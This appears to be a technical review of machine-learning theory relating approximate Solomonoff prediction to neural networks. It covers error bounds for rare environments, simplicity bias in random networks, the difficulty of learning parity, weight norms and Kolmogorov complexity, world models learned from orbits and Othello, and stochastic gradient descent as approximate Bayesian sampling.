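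Suwandi also proves that no single computable predictor keeps a bounded gap to the universal mixture as sequences get longer. By Putnam's argument, some computable sequence defeats the predictor at every step. The mixture gives that sequence some weight, so the gap must eventually grow in proportion to length. In practice this growth could be far too slow to notice, because if the shortest program for the predictor has 1,000 bits, the sequence that defeats it has a weight of around 2^−1,000.

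A limited memory can hurt prediction much sooner. If the first symbol is a fair coin toss and the second always copies it, a predictor that no longer stores the first symbol has an excess log loss of one bit on the second, and further training cannot reduce it.

### Why the average stays small

When Li and Teng average over environments, weighting each as in training, the excess squared error is at most 0.69 · η, or about 0.007 when η is 0.01 bit.

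This follows because the mixture's forecast is a weighted mean of the environments' forecasts. Suppose two environments are equally probable, and they give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 that the next bit is 1. The mixture predicts 0.5, and its average squared error relative to those probabilities is 0.09. A network that predicts 0.6 is further from the first environment but closer to the second, and its average squared error is 0.10. The difference, 0.01, is the squared distance between the network's forecast and the mixture's. The same holds at every step, so the average excess error over a sequence is the total squared distance between the two forecasts, which η limits.

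In the earlier example, the environment has a weight of 2^−20, so the extra error of 5,200 adds only 0.005 to the average. That is nearly all of η, so the same predictor could not fail equally badly in a second environment of the same weight. The worst-case theorem applies to each environment separately, and the worst predictor is different for each one. The average of the worst-case limits would be infinite, because each of the infinitely many environments would contribute w · η/w = η.

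Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks but fail on rare tasks. They also cite earlier work on distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. In that setting, average performance can improve while performance on under-represented groups gets worse. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem shows only that such failures are possible. It also assumes that test tasks occur as often as they did in training, but people choose the tasks in a benchmark, so their frequencies may differ.

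The result holds for squared error and log loss, but not for every measure of error. Suppose a sequence is all 1s with probability 3/4 and all 0s otherwise. The mixture predicts that the first symbol is 1 with probability 3/4, but a forecast of 9/10 has the lowest average squared Hellinger distance. On this measure, the average excess can be proportional to the square root of η, so making the gap 100 times smaller may make the excess only 10 times smaller.

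### Changing the training distribution

Between the average and the single worst environment lie cases in which the test environments have different weights from the training environments. Let C be the largest factor by which any environment's weight increases. Li and Teng prove that the average excess squared error is then at most

0.69 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C · η))²

The limits below assume η is 0.01 bit and are relative to an ideal mixture that uses the test weights from the start.

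| Test environments | C | Limit on average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights as in training | 1 | 0.007 |
| A family with 1% of the training weight | 100 | 8.9 |
| A family with 0.1% of the training weight | 1,000 | 28 |
| One environment of weight 2^−20 | 2^20 | 7,900 |

The last row improves on the earlier limit of 11,500.

The theorem gives a reason to train more on neglected kinds of data. If a family of environments has a total weight of 2^−20, its limit is about 7,900. If the developer generates extra sequences from that family until they make up 1% of the training data, the limit falls to 8.9. Giving the family a share λ of the data replaces η/w with η/λ, however rare the family was before. Li and Teng use this to support what Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested, which is to combine the output of random programs with real data. This guarantees each source a fixed share.

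This argument assumes that training reaches the same η on the new data mixture. Suwandi points out that changing the data can also change how small a gap the network can reach, so moving data from one family to another may not improve the network's predictions. If the added family is hard to learn, η may rise.

The limit applies to the family's average excess, so the excess for a single member can be much larger. Suppose the family has 1,000 equally common members and makes up 1% of the data. The average excess is at most 8.9, but the limit for any one member is about 880. Generating more data for a broad category such as "arithmetic" can therefore still leave a loose limit on the excess for a rare kind of arithmetic problem.

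Li and Teng apply the same theorem to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing network further on a new task. Developers often mix in some of the original data so that the network keeps its earlier abilities. If half the sequences come from each source, the limit on the average excess is about 0.9 for both. If 90% come from the new task, the limit for that task falls to 0.17, while the limit for the original data rises to 3.2. If all come from the new task, the theorem gives no guarantee for the original data.

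The choice of universal machine also matters much more for an approximate predictor than for the exact mixture, where ten extra bits of program length add only about 7 to the limit. For an approximation, if translating between two machines takes at most c bits in either direction, an environment's weight can rise by a factor of up to 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in program length, and the other from rescaling the weights to add up to 1. If c is 10, C can be 2^20, and the limit is again 7,900. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, the limit is useless for any gap that training could reach. A network trained on samples from one machine may never have learned to predict environments that are common under the other machine's prior.

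### Learning from a finite sample

So far, η has been the gap on the true training distribution, but developers can measure loss only on a finite sample. Li and Teng consider a network trained on m sequences of n symbols each. Limited capacity and imperfect optimisation may each add an error to the gap, however large m is. They prove that the probability that the gap exceeds the sum of these two errors by any fixed margin falls exponentially as m grows.

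The expected log loss can still be infinite. Suppose the data are single tosses of a fair coin and the network can represent only two predictors, "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". If all m training tosses come up 0, which happens with probability 2^−m, training picks "always 0". The network's loss is then infinite as soon as a 1 appears. Any nonzero chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. Squared error avoids this because it cannot exceed 2 per symbol. Li and Teng therefore obtain a finite bound on the expected squared error, consisting of the two errors above and a term that shrinks exponentially with m.

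The guarantee is weak in practice because the rate of that shrinkage, in the proof, depends on the square of the probability of the least likely training sequence. If every string of 256 binary symbols can occur, the least likely has a probability of at most 2^−256, so the bound becomes useful only with about 2^512 training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues used 64 million. Networks may well learn from far less data than the proof requires, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

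### Training for the worst case

In the appendices, Li and Teng propose two changes to the training objective to protect rare environments. One is to label the training sequences by category and minimise the excess log loss of the worst category instead of the average. The network doesn't need the labels after training. If its excess log loss in a category is at most η′, its average excess squared error there is at most 0.69 · η′, however rare the category is.

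The excess in each category usually can't reach zero, because the network has to infer its category from the context. With 1,000 categories, a mixture that weights them equally loses at most about ten bits this way, which gives a limit of about 7. But someone has to choose the categories, and a rare environment within a large category is no safer than before. Measuring the excess also requires the lowest achievable loss in each category, which nobody knows for text and no program can compute for the output of arbitrary programs. Li and Teng allow a substitute measure but do not specify one.

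The other proposal needs no labels. It squares the log loss of each whole sequence, or raises it to a higher power, and trains the predictor to minimise the average. In the earlier construction, failing on 10,485 symbols adds only 0.01 to the average log loss but more than 100 to the average squared log loss, so a predictor that is nearly optimal on the new measure cannot fail in this way. With squares, the limit on the error grows with the square root of η/w instead of with η/w, but η is now the gap in squared loss, so the two limits are not directly comparable.

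However, the Bayesian mixture no longer minimises the training objective. The new limit also contains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length, so it does not guarantee that the errors eventually vanish. Li and Teng prove these limits but train no networks. Squared loss may be harder to minimise in practice because a few bad sequences can dominate each gradient.

### Agents that live in one universe

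Meulemans and colleagues ask whether the benefits of Bayesian prediction degrade gracefully when the grain of truth is imperfect and the agent only approximates Bayes' rule. Li and Teng find that approximation degrades performance gracefully on average over environments, but not necessarily in each one. They do not address a missing grain of truth. If the true universe has zero weight, η/w is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

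The average is also less reassuring for an agent than for a chatbot developer. A chatbot's users bring it many different tasks, so a failure in one rare environment affects few users. Each of Meulemans and colleagues' agents lives one long life in one universe. If the network predicts that universe badly, good predictions in other universes do not help the agent.

Acting can make the problem worse, because an agent's choices determine which predictions it needs. Suwandi shows that the effects of a rare environment and a rare action can multiply. If the agent always takes an action that occurred in only 1% of training episodes, the possible error in the earlier example rises from about 5,200 to about 520,000 over a long enough sequence. But if nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the environment from the others, only the action's rarity matters.

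An agent that plans may even favor actions whose rewards the network overestimates, because it chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent chooses among all sequences of L binary actions, and the network overestimates the reward of just one. If L is 20 and the training data come from random actions, the gap is less than a millionth of a bit. The agent still picks that sequence and receives an expected reward of 1/4, when any other sequence would have given it 1/2.

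A small training gap also doesn't guarantee good prediction on sequences longer than those in training. The transformers that had matched context tree weighting failed on these longer sequences. Li and Teng leave this as an open problem, but suggest that a pretrained network could keep learning as new observations arrive, guided by a preference for short descriptions.

The theory also doesn't identify which environments real training neglects. The gap η is a single number, and the theorems allow the errors behind it to occur almost anywhere. In Li and Teng's construction, the predictor fails after one particular string and works normally after similar ones. A network that has learned a general rule for continuing a run of 0s would need a special exception to fail like that. It seems more likely to fail in environments that need their own rule, because learning that rule would do little to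 improve its predictions on common training data. Which rules a network learns easily depends on its architecture and on gradient descent, and neither appears in these theorems.

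## Which functions untrained and trained networks favour

When a network's parameters are set at random, it computes some functions far more often than others, so it has a prior over functions before any training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that this prior favours simple functions. If real data are also simple, this bias would help explain why networks with enough parameters to memorise their training examples still predict new ones well.

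### From random weights to a prior

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. Drawing the parameters at random gives each function f a probability P(f), the share of settings that produce it.

For a single artificial neuron, we can work out these shares by hand. Let the neuron have two inputs, x and y, each either +1 or −1, and let it output 1 if ax + by + c is positive and 0 otherwise. Draw a, b and c uniformly between −1 and 1. Half the time, one of the three is larger in absolute value than the other two combined, so its sign alone determines whether ax + by + c is positive for any given input. The neuron then outputs a constant, or copies or inverts one input. There are six such functions, each with a probability of 1/12. The other half of the time, the neuron computes one of eight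 functions such as "both inputs are +1", each with a probability of 1/16. The remaining two of the sixteen possible functions, "the inputs differ" and "the inputs are equal", have probability zero because no choice of a, b and c produces them. A larger network can compute all sixteen, though generally not with equal probability.

Hutter's inequality for rival priors also limits how common complex functions can be. Applied to P, it gives

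P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f))

where c covers the layout and the distribution of the parameters. If c is 1,000 bits, a function with a K of 1,100 bits has a probability of at most 2^−100.

A network that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy the inequality, so the inequality does not imply that simple functions are common. Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory predicts what a bias would look like but does not prove that there is one, so the case for the bias rests on experiments.

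### Weakening the preference

Even if networks favour simple functions, they might generalise for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the preference. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units, and each unit applied the tanh function to the sum of its inputs. To vary the preference, the researchers drew the starting parameters from a bell curve and changed its spread from 1 to 8. As the spread grows, tanh networks pass from an orderly regime into a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

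The networks computed functions from seven bits to one bit, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. To measure a function's complexity, the researchers wrote its 128 outputs as a string and scored it using a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated passages. They sampled 100 million random settings of the networks' parameters.

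With a spread of 1, P(f) fell by about half with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects cancelled, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average one, but there are so many more complex functions that the network almost always produced one of those.

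If P(f) falls slightly more slowly with complexity K, as 2^−0.9K instead of 2^−K, the total probability of all functions of complexity K grows as 2^0.1K. Functions of complexity 120 are then together about 1,000 times more likely than functions of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues next trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than guessing. The networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a spread of 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Across 1,000 random starts, the networks with the smaller spread typically settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with the larger spread typically settled on a more complex one. Networks trained on handwritten digits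 and small photographs also generalised worse as the spread or the number of layers increased.

A wide spread might also have hurt training. To check this, the researchers multiplied the measured prior by the probability that a function of a given complexity fits the training data. This calculation does not involve gradient descent, yet it predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well. The result does not settle whether gradient descent samples from this prior more generally.

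These experiments are good evidence that the preference matters, but they test only a small part of what Solomonoff's prior covers. Any function of seven bits can be fully described in little more than 128 bits by a table of its outputs. Solomonoff's hypotheses include processes that run indefinitely and have no such table.

### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A very short program can compute it for strings of any length by starting with 0 and flipping the answer at every 1.

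Networks tend to rank functions differently from a simplicity prior. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measures a function by its sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites evidence that transformers favour functions with low sensitivity. The two standards compare as follows for functions of seven bits.

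| Function | Average sensitivity | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | Very short |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | Very short |
| Majority of the bits | 2.2 | Short |
| Typical random function | 3.5 | About 128 bits |
| Parity | 7 | Short |

No function is more sensitive than parity, because flipping any input bit changes its output. Parity's shortest program is about as long as majority's, but parity is more sensitive than a random truth table. The inequality for P(f) allows a simple function like parity to be rare.

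Three bits are enough to show why parity is hard to learn. If the first bit is 1, the other two can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, which give parities of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the parity is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing any two of the bits doesn't help either. For the majority of three bits, by contrast, the first bit alone gives the right answer for six of the eight inputs. A network can learn majority gradually, reducing its loss a little with each bit it takes into account. But a rule for parity that uses all the relevant bits except one does no better than guessing, so the gradient gives little indication of how to change the weights.

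Transformers can represent parity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites explicit constructions, including one in which a later layer stores which counts are odd. In a typical construction, the attention layer averages over positions to find the fraction of bits that are 1. With 100 bits, fractions of 0.50 and 0.51 need opposite answers, so the next layer must compute a curve that swings between 0 and 1 a hundred times. A slight shift in the parameters moves the fraction to the wrong part of the curve. Computing majority from the same fraction requires only one threshold, at 0.50.

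Hahn and Rofin proved that whenever a transformer fits a highly sensitive function, its parameters lie in a steep minimum, where small changes raise the loss sharply. In their experiments, the loss around parity solutions became steeper as inputs grew longer, while the loss around majority solutions hardly changed. Such steep minima take up little of the parameter space, which helps explain why random parameters and noisy gradient steps seldom produce sensitive functions.

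### How much data parity takes

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained a small transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention, on a harder version of the problem. The label was the parity of half of the input bits, and the networks had to learn which half. With 16 input bits, both networks learned the function perfectly from 8,000 examples, although there are 65,536 possible inputs. Memorising the examples would have fitted the training data just as well, so both networks favoured parity over functions with no pattern.

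With longer inputs of 22 bits, the MLP needed about ten times as many examples. The transformer reached only 70% accuracy on new inputs of that length, even with 240,000 examples and 300,000 training steps.

The corresponding programs hardly differ in length. Naming the hidden half takes about 14 bits when there are 16 input bits and about 19 when there are 22, so the limit on the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor rises by only about six bits. The hidden half can also be found efficiently, because each example without noise gives one linear equation about which bits count, and a few dozen examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. Gradient descent, however, works mainly with averages over many examples. Paren cites a classic proof that any method limited to such averages needs exponentially many averages to learn the hardest parities.

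The transformer learned more slowly from fresh data. With 10,000 training steps, it did best when it saw the same 8,000 examples repeatedly, and it failed on inputs longer than 10 bits when every example was new. On 18-bit inputs, it memorised a set of 2,400 examples, reaching 99% accuracy in training but 54% on new inputs. With 80,000 examples, it reached only 51% even in training. Training on the same 80,000 examples for ten times as many steps produced perfect accuracy, so Paren attributes the failure to slow optimisation.

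Generating new sequences at every step of meta-training, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did, prevents a network from memorising a fixed set. If other functions behave like parity, this method can also slow the learning of rules that have short programs but high sensitivity.

The transformer's stronger preference for simple functions helped when Paren made some of the training labels wrong. The MLP often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformer more often learned the underlying parity. But when the inputs also contained five simple clues, each predicting the label correctly 60% of the time, the transformer often failed to learn a complex clue that was always right, even with unlimited data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and used different training settings.

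### The shape of the activation function

Parity is hard for a standard network partly because its units compute the wrong kind of curve. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A single layer of ReLU units needs about one unit per bit to make a zigzag that separates odd counts of 1s from even ones. Replacing ReLU with a cosine reduces the layer to one unit, even though the program for parity stays the same. One unit is enough because the cosine of π times the number of 1s is +1 for even counts and −1 for odd ones.

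According to Paren, Damien Teney and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a network's preference for simple functions depends on components such as its activation function, and in 2025 they designed activation functions that make networks favour complex functions. The activation function also affects how easily researchers can vary this preference. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, changing the spread of the starting parameters had a large effect on tanh networks but almost none on ReLU networks.

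Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the activation functions and the softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) with adjustable curves made of straight segments. They fitted these curves to one task, using examples held back from training the other parameters. They then froze the curves and used them in new networks trained from scratch.

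On decimal addition and nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times faster than standard transformers. They also copied strings of 16 to 20 symbols more accurately, though still imperfectly, after training on strings of up to 10. The researchers had fitted the curves on strings of up to 15. Most of these gains did not transfer to other algorithmic tasks, where the fitted curves often did worse than the standard ones. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over between datasets.

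Addition, nested arithmetic and copying all have short programs, so an architecture that favoured short programs in general should do well on all three. Teney and colleagues leave open whether curves fitted to many tasks at once would avoid the trade-off.

### Small weights and short programs

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat of ETH Zurich proves a direct link between networks and Kolmogorov complexity. The paper concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly until the network signals that it has finished. The context gains one blank position at each step, so the network never runs out of working memory and can run any program. Every parameter is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum size.

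The usual penalty on large parameters is the sum of their squares. Let N(f) be the smallest such sum for any looped transformer that computes f, measured in units of δ². A parameter of size δ then counts as 1, and a parameter of zero costs nothing. The theorem states that

N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the shortest program for f has a million bits, the smallest sum is around 50,000.

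The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can simulate a network with S nonzero parameters by using a list of their positions. Each position takes about log₂ S bits, so the program needs about S · log₂ S bits. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero entries in a large table of parameters. Each position encodes about log₂ K bits. The circuit that reads the table grows more slowly with program length than the number of nonzero entries does, so it adds little to the total for long programs. Another circuit, of fixed size, runs the program.

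A looped transformer can compute parity for inputs of any length with the same few parameters, by flipping a stored bit as it moves along the input. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, which studies transformers without such loops, associates functions like parity with larger parameters.

Musat also shows that the lowest value of the usual training objective, the log loss plus the penalty, corresponds to nearly the best possible compression of the data, which is given by the function that minimises the log loss plus K(f). The strength of the penalty has to match the logarithm of the compressed data's length, but a rough guess at that length is enough, because doubling it from a million bits raises its base-2 logarithm only from about 19.9 to 20.9.

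The theorem covers only the global minimum of the objective, not how training might reach it. No training procedure can always reach it, because the size of the smallest network would give a rough value for K(f), which no program can compute. Gradient descent may well stop at a much larger network that fits the data. Even the global minimum would be a single function, whereas Solomonoff's predictor averages over all computable functions.

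Random parameters do not give looped transformers a simplicity prior the way they seem to for the networks of Mingard and colleagues. Musat considers ever-larger networks whose parameters are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero parameters grows without limit, networks with small parameters almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything. Musat leaves open whether the large networks in the first case might still produce a useful prior.

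A prior that falls exponentially with N(f) does not work either, because no fixed factor per unit of N(f) is large enough for every complexity K. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so the weight of each has to fall about as fast as 2^−K for the total to stay finite. At a K of 1,000, N(f) is about 100, so each unit of N(f) would have to reduce the weight by a factor of 2^10. At a K of a million, the factor would have to be 2^20.

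For ordinary networks without loops, Musat cites a 2025 theorem by Jacot that relates the size of the parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function. A circuit needs separate components for each step a loop would repeat, so its size grows with the length of the computation as well as the length of the program. In this respect, a preference for small circuits resembles the speed prior more than Solomonoff's prior.

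### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg uses the work of Mingard and colleagues as his main example of a doubtful appeal to Solomonoff's theory. He accepts that it is interesting, and possibly significant, that a network's prior resembles the distribution implied by a popular compression algorithm and that this prior suits real data. But he objects to treating the compression algorithm as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and then hoping that Solomonoff's theory will explain why the network works. Every predictor favours what is simple in some language, so researchers who find such a preference still have to work out which kinds of data suit it.

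Parity supports his objection. The networks do favour patterns over noise, but their ranking of functions differs from a ranking by program length, and changing the activation function changes it further. The theorem about looped transformers avoids part of the objection, because it uses K itself instead of a compression algorithm. But K differs by at most a constant between universal machines, and the theorem holds only in the limit, so it holds equally for all of them and cannot single out one Solomonoff prior as the one that networks approximate.

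Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity relative to the network being trained. They model training as choosing the rule that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits needed to encode each label because the rule is imperfect. Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and adds 0.1 bits per label, while a more accurate rule takes 1,200 bits and adds none. The shortcut has the lower total for fewer than 10,000 examples, and the accurate rule has the lower total for more than that.

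They tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was below or above five. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while small watermarks were a precise clue that required memorising many patterns. As the data grew, the networks changed which clue they used, as the calculation predicted.

Marty and colleagues note that the length of a rule depends on the learner, which may already contain knowledge about the task. They estimate this length with prequential coding, which adds up the learner's log loss on each new example as it learns. In Paren's experiments, the transformer needed between 2,400 and 8,000 examples to learn parity on 16 bits. If its loss is about one bit per example until then, the rule is thousands of bits long by this measure, although an ordinary program needs only about 14 bits beyond the general recipe for parity. Their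 model can therefore predict which rules a network learns without implying that the network favours short programs.

### A network trained on planetary orbits

A planet orbiting a star is a small universe with a very short program. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between the two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. This law determines the whole orbit, given the masses, a starting position and a starting velocity.

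Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems (about 20 billion tokens). Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had already learned the relevant physics, but its force predictions were poor. They also used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's outputs on each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, and all five were wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, did not include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's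 law every time.

A similar gap appeared in networks trained on the moves of millions of Othello games. They chose legal moves about 90% of the time or more. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one of them further to output the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. The networks tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as alike. The differences between such boards matter little for predicting the next move, so this training does little to make a network track them.

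The orbit experiment is weaker evidence against a simplicity prior than it first appears. A planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the training data contained little information about the planet's mass, which is part of the force law. The simulated planets also did not pull on one another, so Johannes Kepler's older laws, which describe each orbit as an ellipse, make the same predictions as Newton's law and can also be written as a short program. The network's force predictions followed no single law, which is stronger evidence against a simplicity prior.

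*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network represented each interval by its own list of numbers, which started out random. The lists for neighbouring intervals were therefore unrelated at first. Even after training, the network represented space only roughly, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation.

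Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors in the network's predictions would not build up. Then they varied how many past positions the network was given and tested which quantities a linear formula could compute from its internal values.

| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
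|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The network in effect fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it had a long context, but calculated the force when it had only two positions. Its predictions were more accurate with the long context because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δ, Newton's law gives approximately

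next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration

A network that is given only the current and previous positions can predict well only by computing the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that the law has this form, and they also knew which quantities to look for inside the network. They speculate that a network that has learned the force would generalize better to situations unlike its training data.

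A context of two positions also works only because every simulated star had the same mass. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, but measuring the star's pull takes at least a third, so a network limited to two cannot infer the mass of an unfamiliar star. Solomonoff's predictor would estimate the mass from the whole history and still apply the same short law.

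## Gradient descent as a substitute for Bayesian updating

A network's random starting parameters define a prior over functions. Gradient descent takes one setting of those parameters and adjusts it to reduce the loss, rather than updating the prior by Bayes' rule. Training would match Bayesian updating only if, across many random starts, it produced each function as often as its posterior probability implies. If the network has to fit the data exactly, the functions that fit would have to appear in proportion to their prior probabilities.

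Guess and check draws parameters at random until a network fits the data, so each network that fits is an exact sample from the posterior. This is impractical for all but tiny networks and easy tasks, so it matters whether gradient descent is a fast substitute.

### Noise around a minimum

If the step size stays fixed, the parameters in stochastic gradient descent keep jittering around a minimum of the loss, because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. In the long run they visit each region with a stable frequency, and these frequencies form the stationary distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows how to choose the step size so that this distribution is as close as possible to the posterior.

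With one parameter, the match can be exact. Near the minimum, let the average loss per example be ½aθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature. The posterior after N examples is a bell curve with variance 1/(Na). Gradient descent with step size ε and batches of S examples also produces a bell curve, with variance εb²/(2aS), where b² is the variance of the gradient from a single example. The two variances are equal when

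ε = 2S / (N · b²)

With 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and b² = 1, the right step size is 0.02.

With more parameters, the same step size has to work in every direction. Suppose b² is 1.9 along one parameter and 0.1 along another. The best single step size is still 0.02, but the variance is then 1.9 times the correct value along the first parameter and 0.1 times the correct value along the second. Mandt and colleagues prove that replacing the step size with a suitable matrix makes the samples exact. For a network with a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion entries.

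The derivation treats the steps as continuous motion, the noise as Gaussian and constant near the minimum, and the loss as a quadratic bowl. For linear regression, the predicted spread closely matched the measured one. Mandt and colleagues note that the assumptions often fail early in training, before the parameters are near a minimum, and that the time needed to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. The theory therefore describes the posterior inside one bowl. A simplicity prior has to influence which bowl training reaches, since different bowls can correspond to different functions.

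A related method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds artificial noise of equal strength in every direction. As the step size shrinks to zero, its samples approach the true posterior, but its movement through parameter space becomes infinitely slow. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), ordinary gradient descent would behave like Langevin dynamics if its own noise were constant and equally strong in all directions.

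### Uneven noise changes the objective

In real networks, the gradient noise is very uneven. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) measured it in small image classifiers and found that it occupied only 0.3% to 2% of the available dimensions. The paper also proves that, with such noise, the long-run distribution of the weights favours low values of a function that differs from the training loss. The two functions coincide only if the noise is constant and equal in all directions.

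In the two-parameter example, the stationary distribution is the exact posterior for a different loss, whose curvature is 1.9 times smaller along the first parameter and ten times larger along the second. In general, the minima can also move, so gradient descent may spend much of its time where the gradient of the stated loss is not zero.

Uneven noise also makes the parameters circulate. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 passes through shrunken images of digits and found slow periodic components in its path, which random jitter would not have produced. They suspect that this behaviour helps networks generalise. But their theory assumes that training reaches a steady state, and they acknowledge that engineers usually stop after a few passes. Their result is good evidence that training does not sample exactly from the posterior in the long run, but weaker evidence about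 where ordinary training ends.

Gradient descent can also sample from a posterior without any noise in its steps. Suppose a model predicts a + b, where a and b start as independent draws from the same zero-mean Gaussian, and its only training example has the answer 1. Each step changes a and b by the same amount, so training brings a + b to 1 and leaves a − b at its starting value. If the starting distribution is the prior, a + b and a − b are independent, so conditioning on a + b = 1 also leaves the distribution of a − b unchanged. Each training run from a random start therefore gives an exact posterior sample. Deep networks are not linear in their parameters, so the example is only suggestive for them, but it explains how a trained network could resemble a posterior sample even though the theory of gradient noise fails.

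### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared functions instead of parameters. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent.) They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images, and stopped once it made no training errors. They recorded its answers on 100 new images. Each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers counted as a different function. They repeated this a million times from random starts to estimate how often gradient descent finds each function.

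The researchers estimated the Bayesian probabilities with an approximation that becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide. In that limit, a random network's outputs on any set of images follow a joint bell curve, and a formula gives the correlation between the outputs for each pair of images. The researchers conditioned this bell curve on the training labels, which is a standard calculation. They then drew a million sets of outputs for the test images and classified each output as "odd" or "even" by its sign.

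Training and Bayesian sampling typically gave the common functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, even though the average function had a probability of only about 10^−30. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under either method. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for Bayesian samples.

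Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for optimisers such as Adam, which adapts the step size of each parameter. Training settings still affected test error. In one set of runs with Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised it from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the step size then lowered it to 2.14%.

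The match is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. The researchers found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 error rates. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the same few images being ambiguous for both methods. The experiment also couldn't measure how often training produces rare functions, because they never came up.

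The agreement broke down when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. On 50 test images, trained networks had an error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for Bayesian samples. The functions that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If a few functions occupy vastly more of the parameter space than the others, almost any search will find them. Random labels shrink these differences in volume, so the optimiser's peculiarities matter more.

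### Later tests

Experiments on small networks have given conflicting results on whether gradient descent generalises better than guess and check. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods generalised similarly on very simple tasks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes a later study by Peleg and Hein in which guess and check generalised worse, and widening the network helped only gradient descent. If Peleg and Hein are right, gradient descent adds a useful bias that the prior over functions does not contain.

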